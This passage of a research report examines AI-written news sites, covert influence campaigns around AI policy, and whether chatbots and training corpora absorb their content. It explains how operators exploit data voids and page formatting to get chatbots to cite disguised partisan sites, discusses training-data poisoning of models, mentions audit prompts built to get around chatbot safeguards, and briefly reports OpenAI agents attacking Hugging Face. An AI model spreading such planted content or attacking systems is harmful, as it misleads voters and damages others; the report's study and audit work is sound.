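There is less evidence that Acutus published false facts about AI. In a comment under Johnston's article, a reader who seems to belong to PauseAI accused the site of lying about the group and failing to correct the lies, but did not say what they were. The best-documented example concerns framing. John Sherman, a broadcast journalist who advocates AI safety, had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus referred to "calls for violence". Going by Johnston's paraphrase, the site had presented an inflammatory prediction as an appeal.

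### False balance

Acutus was better suited to misrepresenting who holds an opinion. Several articles cited unnamed Republican Senate staff or strategists who agreed with whichever interest the article favoured. Hynes appeared as an outside commentator in a publication that his firm may have been running. A reader who met the same argument from a professor, a Senate aide and an independent journalist would reasonably give it more weight than a single press release from a lobby group, even though one firm had arranged all three if Johnston's account is right.

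This kind of distortion could change what people think others believe about AI without changing their own views. A legislator might conclude that experts oppose a safety bill, or that voters do not care about it. Survey questions on whether AI is dangerous would not detect this effect. Researchers would have to ask people to estimate how many experts or voters support a measure, and compare those who had seen such articles with those who had not. Acutus has had too few readers to have had much effect of this kind on the general public.

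### False signs of public support

Most documented attempts to fake public feeling about AI have used social media rather than news sites. In June 2026 Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous X accounts that Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had exposed. Johnston and Lorenz connected the organisation to two accounts. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, while "John Doomer" posed as one of them and posted a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before an attack on the property of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

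An invented extremist can damage a movement more than an open opponent can, because he makes its real members look dangerous. Acutus was meanwhile running articles blaming safety campaigners' rhetoric for violence. The two efforts supported the same message, but there is no proof that anyone coordinated them.

Build American AI also paid for an influencer campaign that presented Chinese AI as a threat to Americans. Marketing agencies offered up to $5,000 for a TikTok video, according to Lorenz's reporting in WIRED, which Obsolete quoted. The campaign encouraged people to worry about a foreign rival, without exaggerating or playing down AI risk in general, while the sister super PAC opposed candidates who wanted to regulate American companies. An earlier article, Johnston's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026), pointed to suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative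 influencers against a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The similar wording suggests a common source, but doesn't show who supplied it or whether the influencers were paid.

Foreign operators have tried to increase opposition to AI. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, that produced comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI banned the accounts and found no sign that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own posts. This finding is more believable because the company has an interest in making opposition to data centres look foreign. OpenAI also acknowledged that the operators were exploiting worries Americans already had.

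Fakes on every side also make genuine opinion easier to dismiss. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone within the decade, the response on X prompted conspiracy theories. Obsolete replied that no covert campaign could win more than 100 million views in a day. That argument is reasonable in Coxon's case, but a town meeting or a few hundred letters to a state senator would be much harder to distinguish from a paid campaign.

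### Pressure on sources

The strongest evidence of harm from Acutus concerns a handful of people. In its article on Sherman, the site said it had contacted every organisation on the client list of his video production and consulting firm, which is unrelated to his podcast, to ask whether they knew what he had said and whether they planned to keep working with him. None agreed to comment, but the article named them all and said one had "privately indicated" that it no longer worked with him. It also named a former lieutenant governor who advises Sherman's non-profit and reported that she had not denounced his remarks.

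Real reporters sometimes call a subject's clients too, but they have names and editors, and the client can complain to both. The organisations on Sherman's list could not have known that the questions probably came from software, that the publication might belong to a firm working for the other side, or that the site had hardly any readers. An email implying that a small business is about to be named in a story on political violence is alarming to that business, however few people read the publication.

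How much damage this did is uncertain. The claim that Sherman lost a client comes only from Acutus, whose article gives no reason for the client's departure. Calvin and PauseAI publicised the emails they received, so the tactic failed with them. Anyone who stopped speaking in public after such an email would be much less likely to announce it, so the known cases probably understate the effect. PauseAI had received a request from Michael Chen in February, two months before Calvin did, for an article on "escalating anti-AI radicalism". Because the interviewing was automated, approaching a hundred critics would have taken the operators little more effort than approaching two.

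### What moves opinion about AI

People evidently did not need AI-generated news sites to become worried about advanced AI. PauseAI cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 74% of the British public agreed that preventing AI from "quickly reaching superhuman capabilities" should be a priority, and 60% supported a global treaty to ban AI more intelligent than humans. In June of that year, NewsGuard's list of AI content farms had only 277 entries, and Acutus did not yet exist.

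PauseAI's spring 2026 article reports that 73% of people in the United States support robust regulation, and that 64% think superhuman AI should wait until someone proves it safe and controllable, or should never be built. The second figure combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban. The exact percentages deserve some caution because campaigners quote the polls that suit them, and people tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them. Each figure is also a single measurement. To show what changed opinion during 2026, a pollster would have to ask the same question before and after an event.

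Without such a series, the attention that the site and the resignation each drew offers some guidance. Coxon's warning got more than 100 million views in a day, while Johnston found four posts linking to Acutus on all of X. One person can account for several views, and people who see a warning may not believe it. But with a gap this large, the site is very unlikely to have affected public opinion more than the resignation did. News of OpenAI agents attacking the AI company Hugging Face had also already led to a long run of coverage that summer.

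Open political spending was also far larger than anything Acutus could have cost. Leading the Future and its affiliates had spent more than $18 million on campaign advertisements by June. In late October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs were changing tactics in the face of a bipartisan backlash. Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million in all, but after intense criticism he decided not to give the rest, according to a New York Times report summarised in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). The backlash suggests that goodwill for AI is hard to buy, even with a large budget and a real audience, although support for the industry might have been lower still without the advertisements.

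A covert site would have to reach roughly one American adult in ten, or some 27 million people, to shift average national support for a policy by one point, assuming each reader's support moved by the roughly 10 points that Gallegos and colleagues measured. It would need even more readers in practice, since few visitors read a complete argument.

No known study has measured what AI-written news sites do to public opinion about AI risk. On the available evidence, Acutus had no detectable effect on the public, and The Editorial misled an unknown number of people, some of them journalists, about one story. The case for concern about national opinion therefore depends on sites better made or better promoted than these two, or on content reaching people who never visit the sites.

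## Whether chatbots repeat what the sites publish

A site that hardly anyone visits can still reach voters if a chatbot uses its pages to answer their questions. In October 2026, ChatGPT cited sites that were about five weeks old in roughly half of its answers to a set of test questions about American elections. The evidence on Russia's Pravda network is more mixed, largely because the two best-known studies used different questions and different definitions of failure.

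### How a page gets into an answer

A chatbot first determines whether to search the web or answer a question from what its model learned in training. If it searches, it turns the question into one or more queries. A question about which council candidate would do most to lower rents might become the candidates' names followed by "housing policy".

The software sends the queries to a search index, a stored copy of pages that a crawler has collected. A page that no crawler has visited usually can't appear in the results. The search engine ranks the matching pages by how well they fit the query and by signs of trustworthiness, such as links from other sites. The software then passes text from a few of the highest-ranking pages to the language model, which writes an answer and attaches links to some of those pages.

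"These chatbots are doing traditional search," one interviewee told WTOP, so whatever raises a page in search results also helps it get into a chatbot's answer. But a search engine lists sites for the user to choose from, while a chatbot selects the sites and merges the results into a few paragraphs.

A chatbot can cite a page without repeating its claims. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) notes that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers. An audit therefore needs to count citations and repeated claims separately.

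### Why minor races favour a purpose-built site

Suppose a chatbot reads the five highest-ranking pages for a query. If 200 existing pages discuss where two Senate candidates stand on housing, a new site has to outrank at least 196 of them to be read. If only three pages discuss a city council race, the chatbot reads the new site even if it ranks last. This is why a data void, a query with few reliable pages, is so useful to an operator with no reputation.

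News publishers sometimes add to the lack of information available to chatbots. Many block AI companies' crawlers, as Johnson (2026) pointed out in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*. Even if a newspaper has covered the council race thoroughly, a chatbot that can't read its articles will work from whatever else is available.

A void can also form around a claim that is too new for anyone to have checked. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described how false stories spread distinctive terms across fringe sites. Searching for those terms mostly finds pages that promote the story. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims, according to the Council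 on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Talarico's race was among the most prominent in the country, so a void can form around a new claim even when the candidate is heavily covered.

### Crawler permissions, question-and-answer pages and llms.txt

Operators who want chatbots to use their pages have three common techniques, and the evidence for them is uneven.

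The oldest way for a site to influence whether chatbots use its pages is to publish a file called robots.txt, which tells each crawler which pages it may collect. webhosting.today's *We audited the AI crawl posture of hosting companies* (2026) explains that the file can name AI companies' crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, one by one. A newer line lets a site allow AI tools to use a page in answers but not in training. Blocking a crawler can keep a page out of answers, but explicitly allowing one probably adds little, since crawlers treat a site with no restrictions as open.

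The second technique is to write pages as questions and answers. If a voter asks which candidate is better on housing and a page has almost the same question as a heading, the page closely matches the query and the model can reuse its answer with little change. This is plausible, and search specialists have long given similar advice, but no public experiment has compared the same political content with and without the formatting.

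The third is an llms.txt file, a plain-text list of a site's pages with short descriptions for AI tools. Despite the similar name, it doesn't grant or refuse access. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) cites two studies suggesting that crawlers mostly ignore it. One, a study of 137,210 domains by the software company Ahrefs, found that 97% of their llms.txt files were never requested. The other covered a single site for two months and found no visits to the file from the main AI crawlers.

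An llms.txt file is also weak evidence of an operator's intentions, because many owners probably don't know that their site has one. About 12% of the sites that Common Crawl sampled had the file, and templates or plugins had produced roughly two-thirds of the files. The website builder Wix alone accounted for 41%.

### The 37-site network

In October 2026 VisionHeight, an Israeli threat intelligence company, described 37 websites with names like the Peach State Bulletin that promoted candidates in American elections. Some looked like news outlets and others like opinion sites, and they cited one another. Many pages consisted of hundreds of slightly varied statements that a candidate was "the stronger choice" for voters who cared about housing, taxes or another subject. VisionHeight's chief technology officer, Nitsan Daniel, told Johnson that the company had since traced the operation to at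 least 14 states and 460 pages. She said Perplexity, an AI search service, had listed one of the sites, the Tarheel State Report, as its first source for an answer.

Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) summarises Huo's investigation for NPR, which tested the network more systematically. Ten of the 37 sites posed as local news outlets, and each promoted one Democrat in a competitive House race. Each of these candidates also had a second site that published opinion articles urging people to vote for them. The remaining sites covered other federal, state and local candidates, mostly Democrats, and some races for nonpartisan offices such as judgeships.

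NPR wrote 37 questions and put each one once to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search on 22 and 23 October. (The number of questions matches the number of sites only by coincidence, as far as anyone has reported.)

| Product | Result |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Cited the network in 19 answers |
| Gemini | Cited it in none, and declined to answer 7 questions |
| Google search, first page | Showed none of the sites |
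| Google's AI Overview | Mentioned none of the sites |

Of the 19 ChatGPT answers, 17 cited one of the sites posing as a local outlet and two cited a state-level site. When asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, said he had the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon described itself as reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 stories it had published were about McCann.

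ChatGPT's statement may have been accurate. If one candidate's supporters publish a detailed page on every subject and nobody does the same for the opponent, a comparison of the available pages will favour the first candidate even if every claim is true. The sites are still deceptive because they present promotion as local reporting.

#### Who made the sites

One operator almost certainly created the whole network. Registration and security certificate data show that someone set up all 37 sites on 15 September and registered all but one within eight minutes. Andreas Sjöstedt of the forensics company Erebus also gathered these data, independently of VisionHeight's research.

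Nobody has identified that operator. JoAnna Mendoza, an Arizona candidate promoted by the network, told NPR that she was not behind the sites and did not know who was. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, the party's House campaign arm, also denied involvement. NPR got no reply from McCann or from three super PACs that support Democrats: House Majority PAC, Tomorrow Together and American Bridge 21st Century. Their silence is poor evidence that any of them was responsible. The sites' support for Democrats narrows the list of likely sponsors, but a supporter acting alone or a consultant advertising a technique could also have afforded 37 domains.

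The evidence that AI wrote the articles is suggestive at best. VisionHeight noted that the operator posted articles in large batches during September and October and may have used AI to write them. But a few writers could easily produce 460 pages in a month, particularly if they reused sentences, and a simple template could also have produced the repeated statements. Running a good AI text detector on the longer articles would be an easy way to find out more.

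#### What the companies replied

OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said that ChatGPT's search tools draw on a range of sources so that people can "make their own judgements", and that the company acts to improve answers when it learns of problems. It is hard for people to judge a source that hides its sponsor. After Evans's reply, NPR asked ChatGPT one question five more times. It cited the Kalamazoo Beacon every time, but only some of the answers included the claim about McCann's plan.

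Google said that its AI features rely on its search ranking systems, which aim to block spam. But VisionHeight found that at least one of the sites had appeared on Google's first page in early October, above the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Google said it had detected a policy violation and taken "swift action". VisionHeight published its findings on 14 October, eight days before NPR began testing, so Google's clean result in NPR's test can't show whether its filters would have excluded the network without that publicity. ChatGPT was still citing the sites after VisionHeight published its findings.

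#### What the test can and cannot show

A result of 19 out of 37 questions is compatible with a true rate of about 36% to 67% for questions of this kind. Gemini's zero is compatible with a rate of up to about 10% of the questions it answered. NPR warned that repeating a question can produce a very different answer, although the choice of source seemed more stable than the wording across the five repeated runs.

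The questions also concerned races the operator had written pages about, so the result doesn't mean that half of ChatGPT's answers about American politics cite disguised partisan sites. It does show that someone with no known reputation could get a new site cited for chosen questions within five weeks. Five weeks is too short for the usual cycle of training a new model, so retrieval is by far the most likely explanation.

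The number of voters who asked such questions is uncertain. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* estimated that in August people sent AI models about 40,000 prompts a week about the midterms, and that 70% to 85% of political prompts went to ChatGPT. Evertune sells analysis of chatbot answers, so it has a reason to make the audience look large. If its figure is a national total and every prompt concerned a House race, that would be about 90 a week in each of the 435 districts. If three-quarters of those went to ChatGPT and half of the answers cited the network, a targeted district would have had around 35 such answers a week. The number must have risen before election day, but even ten times as many would be 350 a week in a district of roughly 760,000 people.

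### What campaigns do openly

Political groups in both parties are also trying to influence chatbots under their own names. Renée DiResta, who studies influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns to adapt their messages for chatbots, but that posing as news outlets is deceptive.

Six months before the midterms, most strategists interviewed by NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, had done little about it. But American Bridge had begun publishing its research on Republican candidates in a form that chatbots could easily search, and its president, Pat Dennis, said that "nobody has written that playbook yet". NPR presumably contacted the group about the 37 sites partly because this work was known, but the work is not evidence that the group is connected to them. Two analysts from Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign built a tool called Caucus AI, which records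 how Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT answer questions about candidates in each state and which sources they use.

Operatives generally advised candidates to publish the same plain policy statements on their own websites and on several platforms. They believed Gemini relied more on YouTube and Grok more on X. Wikipedia mattered too, but campaigns found it hard to edit.

A later study gave them somewhat better evidence. According to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*, the chatbots mostly cited news coverage, but the strongest individual references were explainers, including ones from party platforms and campaign websites. The study also found that chatbots reproduced a party's argument more coherently when campaign pages, official records and press coverage all framed it the same way. A disguised network imitates this agreement by publishing the "press coverage"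 itself.

### Why two audits of Pravda claims disagree

The larger dispute over chatbots concerns the Pravda network. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reported in March that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots the following month and found a rate of 5%.

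| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in 3 styles | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Counted as a failure | Repeating the claim as fact or with only a caveat | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers with links to Pravda | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The two studies' results are much closer on links than on false claims, so most of the disagreement must come from how the chatbots were questioned and how their answers were scored.

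NewsGuard tested each claim with three styles of prompt: a neutral question about whether it was true ("innocent"), a question that assumed it was ("leading"), and a prompt designed to elicit misinformation ("malign"), sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. A third of the answers therefore came from malign prompts, which few ordinary users would write. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for each style, but its examples show that chatbots also repeated false claims in response to the other two. Six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and four repeated a staged story when NewsGuard neutrally asked whether Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump.

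Alyukov and colleagues based five questions on NewsGuard's claims but worded them all neutrally. Three more questions concerned well-known falsehoods that major news outlets had already debunked, and the remaining five came from obscure Pravda stories, such as one about 13 American biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. They asked for a yes or no before any explanation, which leaves less room for the vague, half-accepting answers that NewsGuard counts as failures.

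Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts and for counting answers as failures even when the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. The second criticism is only partly fair, because NewsGuard's rules count an answer as a debunk if it identifies the claim as misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim with a milder caution counts as a failure, though it could reasonably be scored either way.

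Both samples are effectively smaller than their number of answers. Alyukov and colleagues collected 416 answers by asking four chatbots 13 questions eight times each, four times in Britain and four in Switzerland. Three of the chatbots gave inconsistent verdicts in only 3% to 4% of comparisons, so the repetitions added little information. The sample is closer to 52 observations, one for each question and chatbot.

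The average also combines widely differing rates across chatbots. ChatGPT and Gemini never linked to Pravda, and Grok did so in 6 of 104 answers. Microsoft's Copilot accounted for the rest, linking to Pravda in 28 of 104 answers (27%). Most of Copilot's links appeared in answers that disputed the claim or called it unverified. Across all four chatbots, only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

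#### Whether Pravda caused the false answers

A chatbot can repeat a claim that Pravda published without getting it from Pravda. In NewsGuard's audit, 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 of all the answers linked to the network's false stories. At least 95 of the false answers therefore had no such link, although two of the ten chatbots never cite sources. In the other study, Gemini confirmed the most falsehoods and never linked to Pravda.

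NewsGuard's *March 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims from the general news 30.9% of the time, only slightly less than the 33% rate for claims that Pravda had spread. The claims and the set of chatbots differed, so this doesn't prove that the network had no effect, but it suggests that the 33% figure mostly measures how chatbots handled any false claim under this method.

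Alyukov and colleagues attributed chatbots' links to Pravda to data voids rather than successful manipulation. Their three questions about well-known falsehoods produced no links to Pravda, while their five obscure questions produced 20 and NewsGuard's five produced 14. If flooding the web had given the network general influence over chatbots, its sites should have appeared in answers about the well-known falsehoods too. But the researchers had based the obscure questions on Pravda's own stories, so hardly any other pages could have matched them. The result shows how chatbots respond when there is a data void, but not how often real users ask questions that lead to one.

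The two explanations are also compatible, as an article in Riddle, an online journal about Russia, argued. A network that publishes millions of articles a year will fill many voids even if nobody targets them. Alyukov and colleagues accepted that a campaign could target voids deliberately, but doubted that Pravda did, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. The 37 American sites fit deliberate targeting far better, because their operator chose specific races and wrote pages for the questions voters might ask about them.

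### The audits of 2026

Since those two studies, chatbots have come to search the web more often and refuse fewer questions, with mixed effects. NewsGuard found that the rate at which chatbots repeated falsehoods rose from 18% to 35% in the year to 2025. Its editor McKenzie Sadeghi attributed the increase to chatbots that had once declined to answer but now relied on live search results.

The newest figures for Russian claims are lower than the one third NewsGuard originally found, but no two audits measured the same thing. Decode39's *Claude's propaganda blind spot* reported that in late April 2026 Anthropic's Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 15% of NewsGuard's tests, which used everyday wording. According to NewsGuard, in a May 2025 audit Claude repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 3 of 45 answers (6.7%) and never cited Pravda when it did. If the new test was about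 the same size, the number of false answers rose from three to about seven, which could easily be due to chance or the different wording.

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published an audit of how chatbots respond to claims from a different Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation, a fake human rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin, is under American and European sanctions. The researchers put 50 claims from ten of its articles to five companies' models in English, French and German. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of the answers endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, while 52% rejected or debunked them in some way. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. The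 failure rate is either 16.6% or 47.5%, depending on whether leaving out the sanctions counts as a failure.

The Demos audit is weaker evidence of what the public sees in current chatbots. It tested several small or older models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI objected that its model had since been retired and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral said Demos had tested its bare model rather than its finished product, which adds its own checks.

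In *AI Manipulation*, the report behind the audit, Miller also argued that the operation had configured its pages for machines, citing the 98% of pages that let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. This is weak evidence without a comparison group. The figure may refer to the usual setting for the length of search previews, which popular publishing tools make unlimited by default. CyberScoop's page carrying Johnson's article has the same setting.

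The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes another 2026 test, which ranked Anthropic's models first at recognising Russian disinformation and Mistral's in the bottom third. Claude, an Anthropic model, graded the answers, which could have favoured Anthropic's models, although human experts checked the grading. The models had no web search, so the ranking shows how well they resist propaganda using only what they learned in training, not which pages they would retrieve.

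### What a fair test would need

A better audit would start with questions people actually ask. AI companies could supply anonymous samples, or researchers could ask a panel of voters to share their political conversations with chatbots. The sample should include minor races in proportion to how often people ask about them. Using only obscure questions would exaggerate exposure, but leaving them out in favor of famous falsehoods would miss the subjects that few reliable sources cover.

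A study of whether chatbots repeat the sites' claims would also need a comparison group. For partisan sites, researchers could match each race that a network covers with a similar race that it ignores. For Pravda, they could pair each claim on its sites with an equally obscure falsehood that the network never carried. If chatbots gave false answers to 5% of the comparison questions and 13% of the questions about material the network covered, about 200 different questions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking the same 13 questions repeatedly cannot replace that many different questions.

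The researchers should use the same products as the public, with the normal settings, and record the date and version. Alyukov and colleagues used the ordinary web versions and let each chatbot search or not. A new audit should also note which answers involved a search and repeat each question on several days. It should test before and after anyone publicises the sites, to distinguish filters a company already had from fixes it rushed out after the publicity.

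Coders who don't know which group a question belongs to should record whether each answer cites the site, repeats its claim, contradicts that claim or names the site's sponsor. Publishing these results separately, along with every prompt, would let readers apply NewsGuard's strict standard or Alyukov's narrower one to the same data.

Researchers could test whether formatting affects what chatbots cite without misleading voters. They would publish true but little-known facts, such as the histories of small public buildings, on new websites, and randomly give some pages a question-and-answer layout, some an llms.txt file, some both and some neither. Within a few weeks, they could see which technique made a difference by comparing how often chatbots cited each group of pages.

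## Whether the sites contaminate the training of future models

The 37 American sites reached ChatGPT's answers within weeks, too soon for training to be a likely explanation. But a model that learns a claim during training can repeat it without searching the web or linking to a source. Some text from AI-written news sites ends up in the archives that developers train on. There is good evidence that state media in those archives slants what models write, but no known study has found the same effect from AI-written partisan sites.

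### From web page to training corpus

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in trillions of tokens of text. OpenAI and Anthropic collect web pages with their own crawlers. Many other developers start with Common Crawl, which releases a new crawl every month or two, according to Hugging Face's *FineWeb*. The April 2024 crawl contained 2.7 billion pages.

A site's design can keep its articles out of Common Crawl's archive. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that republishes state media, loads its articles with JavaScript after the page opens. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so DFRLab found no article text in the several archived pages it checked. Pravda's English-language site gives crawlers a list of its pages. Common Crawl had archived 37 of the site's articles by November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

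Developers then discard most of what the crawler collected, and few explain how. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) explain in full how they turned 96 crawls into an English corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The last column of this table is an inference from their rules.

| Step | What it removes | Tokens left | Likely effect on AI-written news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction and basic filters | Menus, adult sites, other languages, gibberish | 36 trillion | Ordinary articles in English pass |
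| Deduplication | Near-copies of other pages | 20 trillion | Copied articles go, rewritten ones stay |
| Layout rules | Pages with few full sentences or many repeated lines | 15 trillion | Articles pass, lists of links go |

Deduplication treats copied and rewritten articles very differently. The software breaks each page into every run of five consecutive words and estimates what share of these runs two pages have in common. If that share is s, the settings that Penedo and colleagues chose give the following chance of treating the pages as duplicates:

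chance = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Two pages that share 90% of their five-word runs almost always count as duplicates. The chance falls to 77% for pages that share 75% of their runs, and to 5% for pages that share half. When Pravda posts the same English article on several sites, deduplication should therefore remove all but one copy. A CopyCop rewrite of a Fox News story would survive, because changing every fifth word is enough to leave the two articles with no five-word run in common. Translations also survive, since they share almost no words with the original.

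Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because models trained on a corpus without any repeats did worse. An article that stays online can therefore enter the corpus once per crawl. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb and its multilingual sister corpus, but only 58 million after removing repeats between crawls.

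Repetition probably helps a model memorise a text. DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model wrote out the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. In the same test, the model did not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, a site in the Doppelganger campaign, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab could not run a meaningful test on Pravda because the network published most of its articles after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

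### Why fluent text passes quality filters

Many developers add a filter that scores each page for quality. Penedo and colleagues had a language model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small program to imitate the ratings. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 reduced the corpus from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. The filter favoured subjects such as education, history and politics over entertainment and travel, so an article on an election might score higher than one on a film star.

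Some filters may favour AI prose directly. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that the developers of DCLM, another large corpus, trained their filter to separate ordinary web pages from examples of good text written by a language model. A content farm's articles probably resemble those examples more than most web pages do. But *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026), a study of social media comments, found that standard filters placed most AI-written comments in the middle tier of quality, while human comments were spread more widely across the tiers.

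These filters are better at rejecting bad text than at recognising good text, according to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025). One filter in that study had learned to score short texts higher. The filters don't check whether claims are true, so a well-written false story won't necessarily score badly.

The one direct count of suspect pages before and after filtering is unreliable. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi found that pages from a list of "Pravda" domains were 15 times as common in the high-quality part of Nvidia's Nemotron corpus as in the low-quality part. But his counts go back to 2013, a decade before the network appeared, so they probably include real newspapers called Pravda, which a quality filter ought to rate highly.

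Developers may also filter less in future. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on samples of Common Crawl. Small models did best on filtered text, but larger ones that trained for long enough did best on unfiltered text, and even learned something from pages whose words the researchers had shuffled. They named false content that looks like high-quality text as a possible exception. They did not find much of it in Common Crawl, but their copy stopped before 2023, when AI-written news sites had barely begun to appear.

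After filtering, the developer mixes the web text with other sources, such as books and Wikipedia, and decides how often to repeat each one. Propaganda can enter this mixture indirectly through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cited Pravda's sites as sources. If an editor has also copied a claim from one of those sites into an article, a filter that blocks Pravda's domains won't remove it.

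### Model collapse

AI-written text can also pass one model's errors and habits on to the next. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when models train on the output of earlier models. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models degraded severely when each generation trained only on text from previous ones.

A bell curve shows how this happens. Take 100 numbers from a normal distribution and calculate their average and variance, a measure of how spread out they are. These two figures are the "model". Use it to generate 100 new numbers, fit a second model to those, and repeat. A sample lies slightly closer to its own average than to the true one, so each fit underestimates the spread. For samples of n numbers,

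expected variance after t generations = original variance × (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With n = 100, only 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations, and rare values become much rarer. In the original distribution, about one number in 370 is more than three standard deviations from the average. In a model with the same average and 37% of the variance, about one in 1.4 million is that far from it. In text, the equivalent would be losing unusual facts, phrasings and opinions.

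Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that developers do not throw away human text each time they train a model. They found that collapse did not occur if each generation's output was an addition to the human text instead of a replacement. Researchers have proved for linear regression, a simple statistical method, that errors then stop growing, as *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports. The bell curve behaves in the same way. If each model learns from the original 100 numbers plus everything generated since,

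expected variance after t generations = original variance × (1 − 1/n) × (1 − 1/4n) × (1 − 1/9n) × … × (1 − 1/t²n)

With n = 100, the variance never falls below 98% of its original value, however many generations follow.

Other researchers still consider small amounts of AI text harmful. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites work arguing that adding text to existing training data only delays collapse, and that developers may need fresh human text for every generation of models. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that training data that is as little as 0.1% synthetic can stop a model from improving as the dataset grows.

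Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing much worse than a model would have done with the same amount of natural data. In the bell curve example with accumulation, the pile contains 10,000 numbers after 100 generations, but only the first 100 are real. An estimate of the true average from that pile is typically wrong by 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the 100 real numbers alone and 0.01 for 10,000 real numbers. The model has kept its variety, so it has not collapsed in Shumailov's sense, but the 9,900 synthetic numbers have added no information.

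Real training is much closer to adding synthetic data to real data than to replacing it. Older crawls still exist, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of web pages still contain no AI text. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable if synthetic data replaces all real data, but argues that keeping even 1% of real data changes the outcome.

Developers also add AI text deliberately. Of the 6.3 trillion tokens in *Nemotron-CC* (2024), 1.9 trillion are synthetic, and several recent models have trained on hundreds of billions of such tokens, according to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). Hugging Face, which publishes synthetic training data itself, says it is a misconception that training on such data inevitably causes collapse. AI text can also make up for a shortage of human text. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*,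 a program trained to recognise emotions on a small set of human comments plus AI-written ones did nearly as well as one trained on the full human set.

These successes do not show that content farms are harmless. A developer who makes synthetic text chooses the source documents and can check the results, while a content farm publishes whatever its model produces, including any invented claims. The next generation of models is therefore more likely to learn false facts than to collapse.

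### A tiny share of a corpus, a large share of a topic

The LLM grooming hypothesis is that operators can slant a model by publishing enough text for it to learn from. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* presents this as an established fact about Pravda, citing a NewsGuard audit in which chatbots repeated the network's claims a third of the time. The audit can't support that conclusion, because most of the chatbots could search the web and may have found the claims there rather than learned them in training. NewsGuard itself described Pravda as infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data" (quoted in Meduza, 2025).

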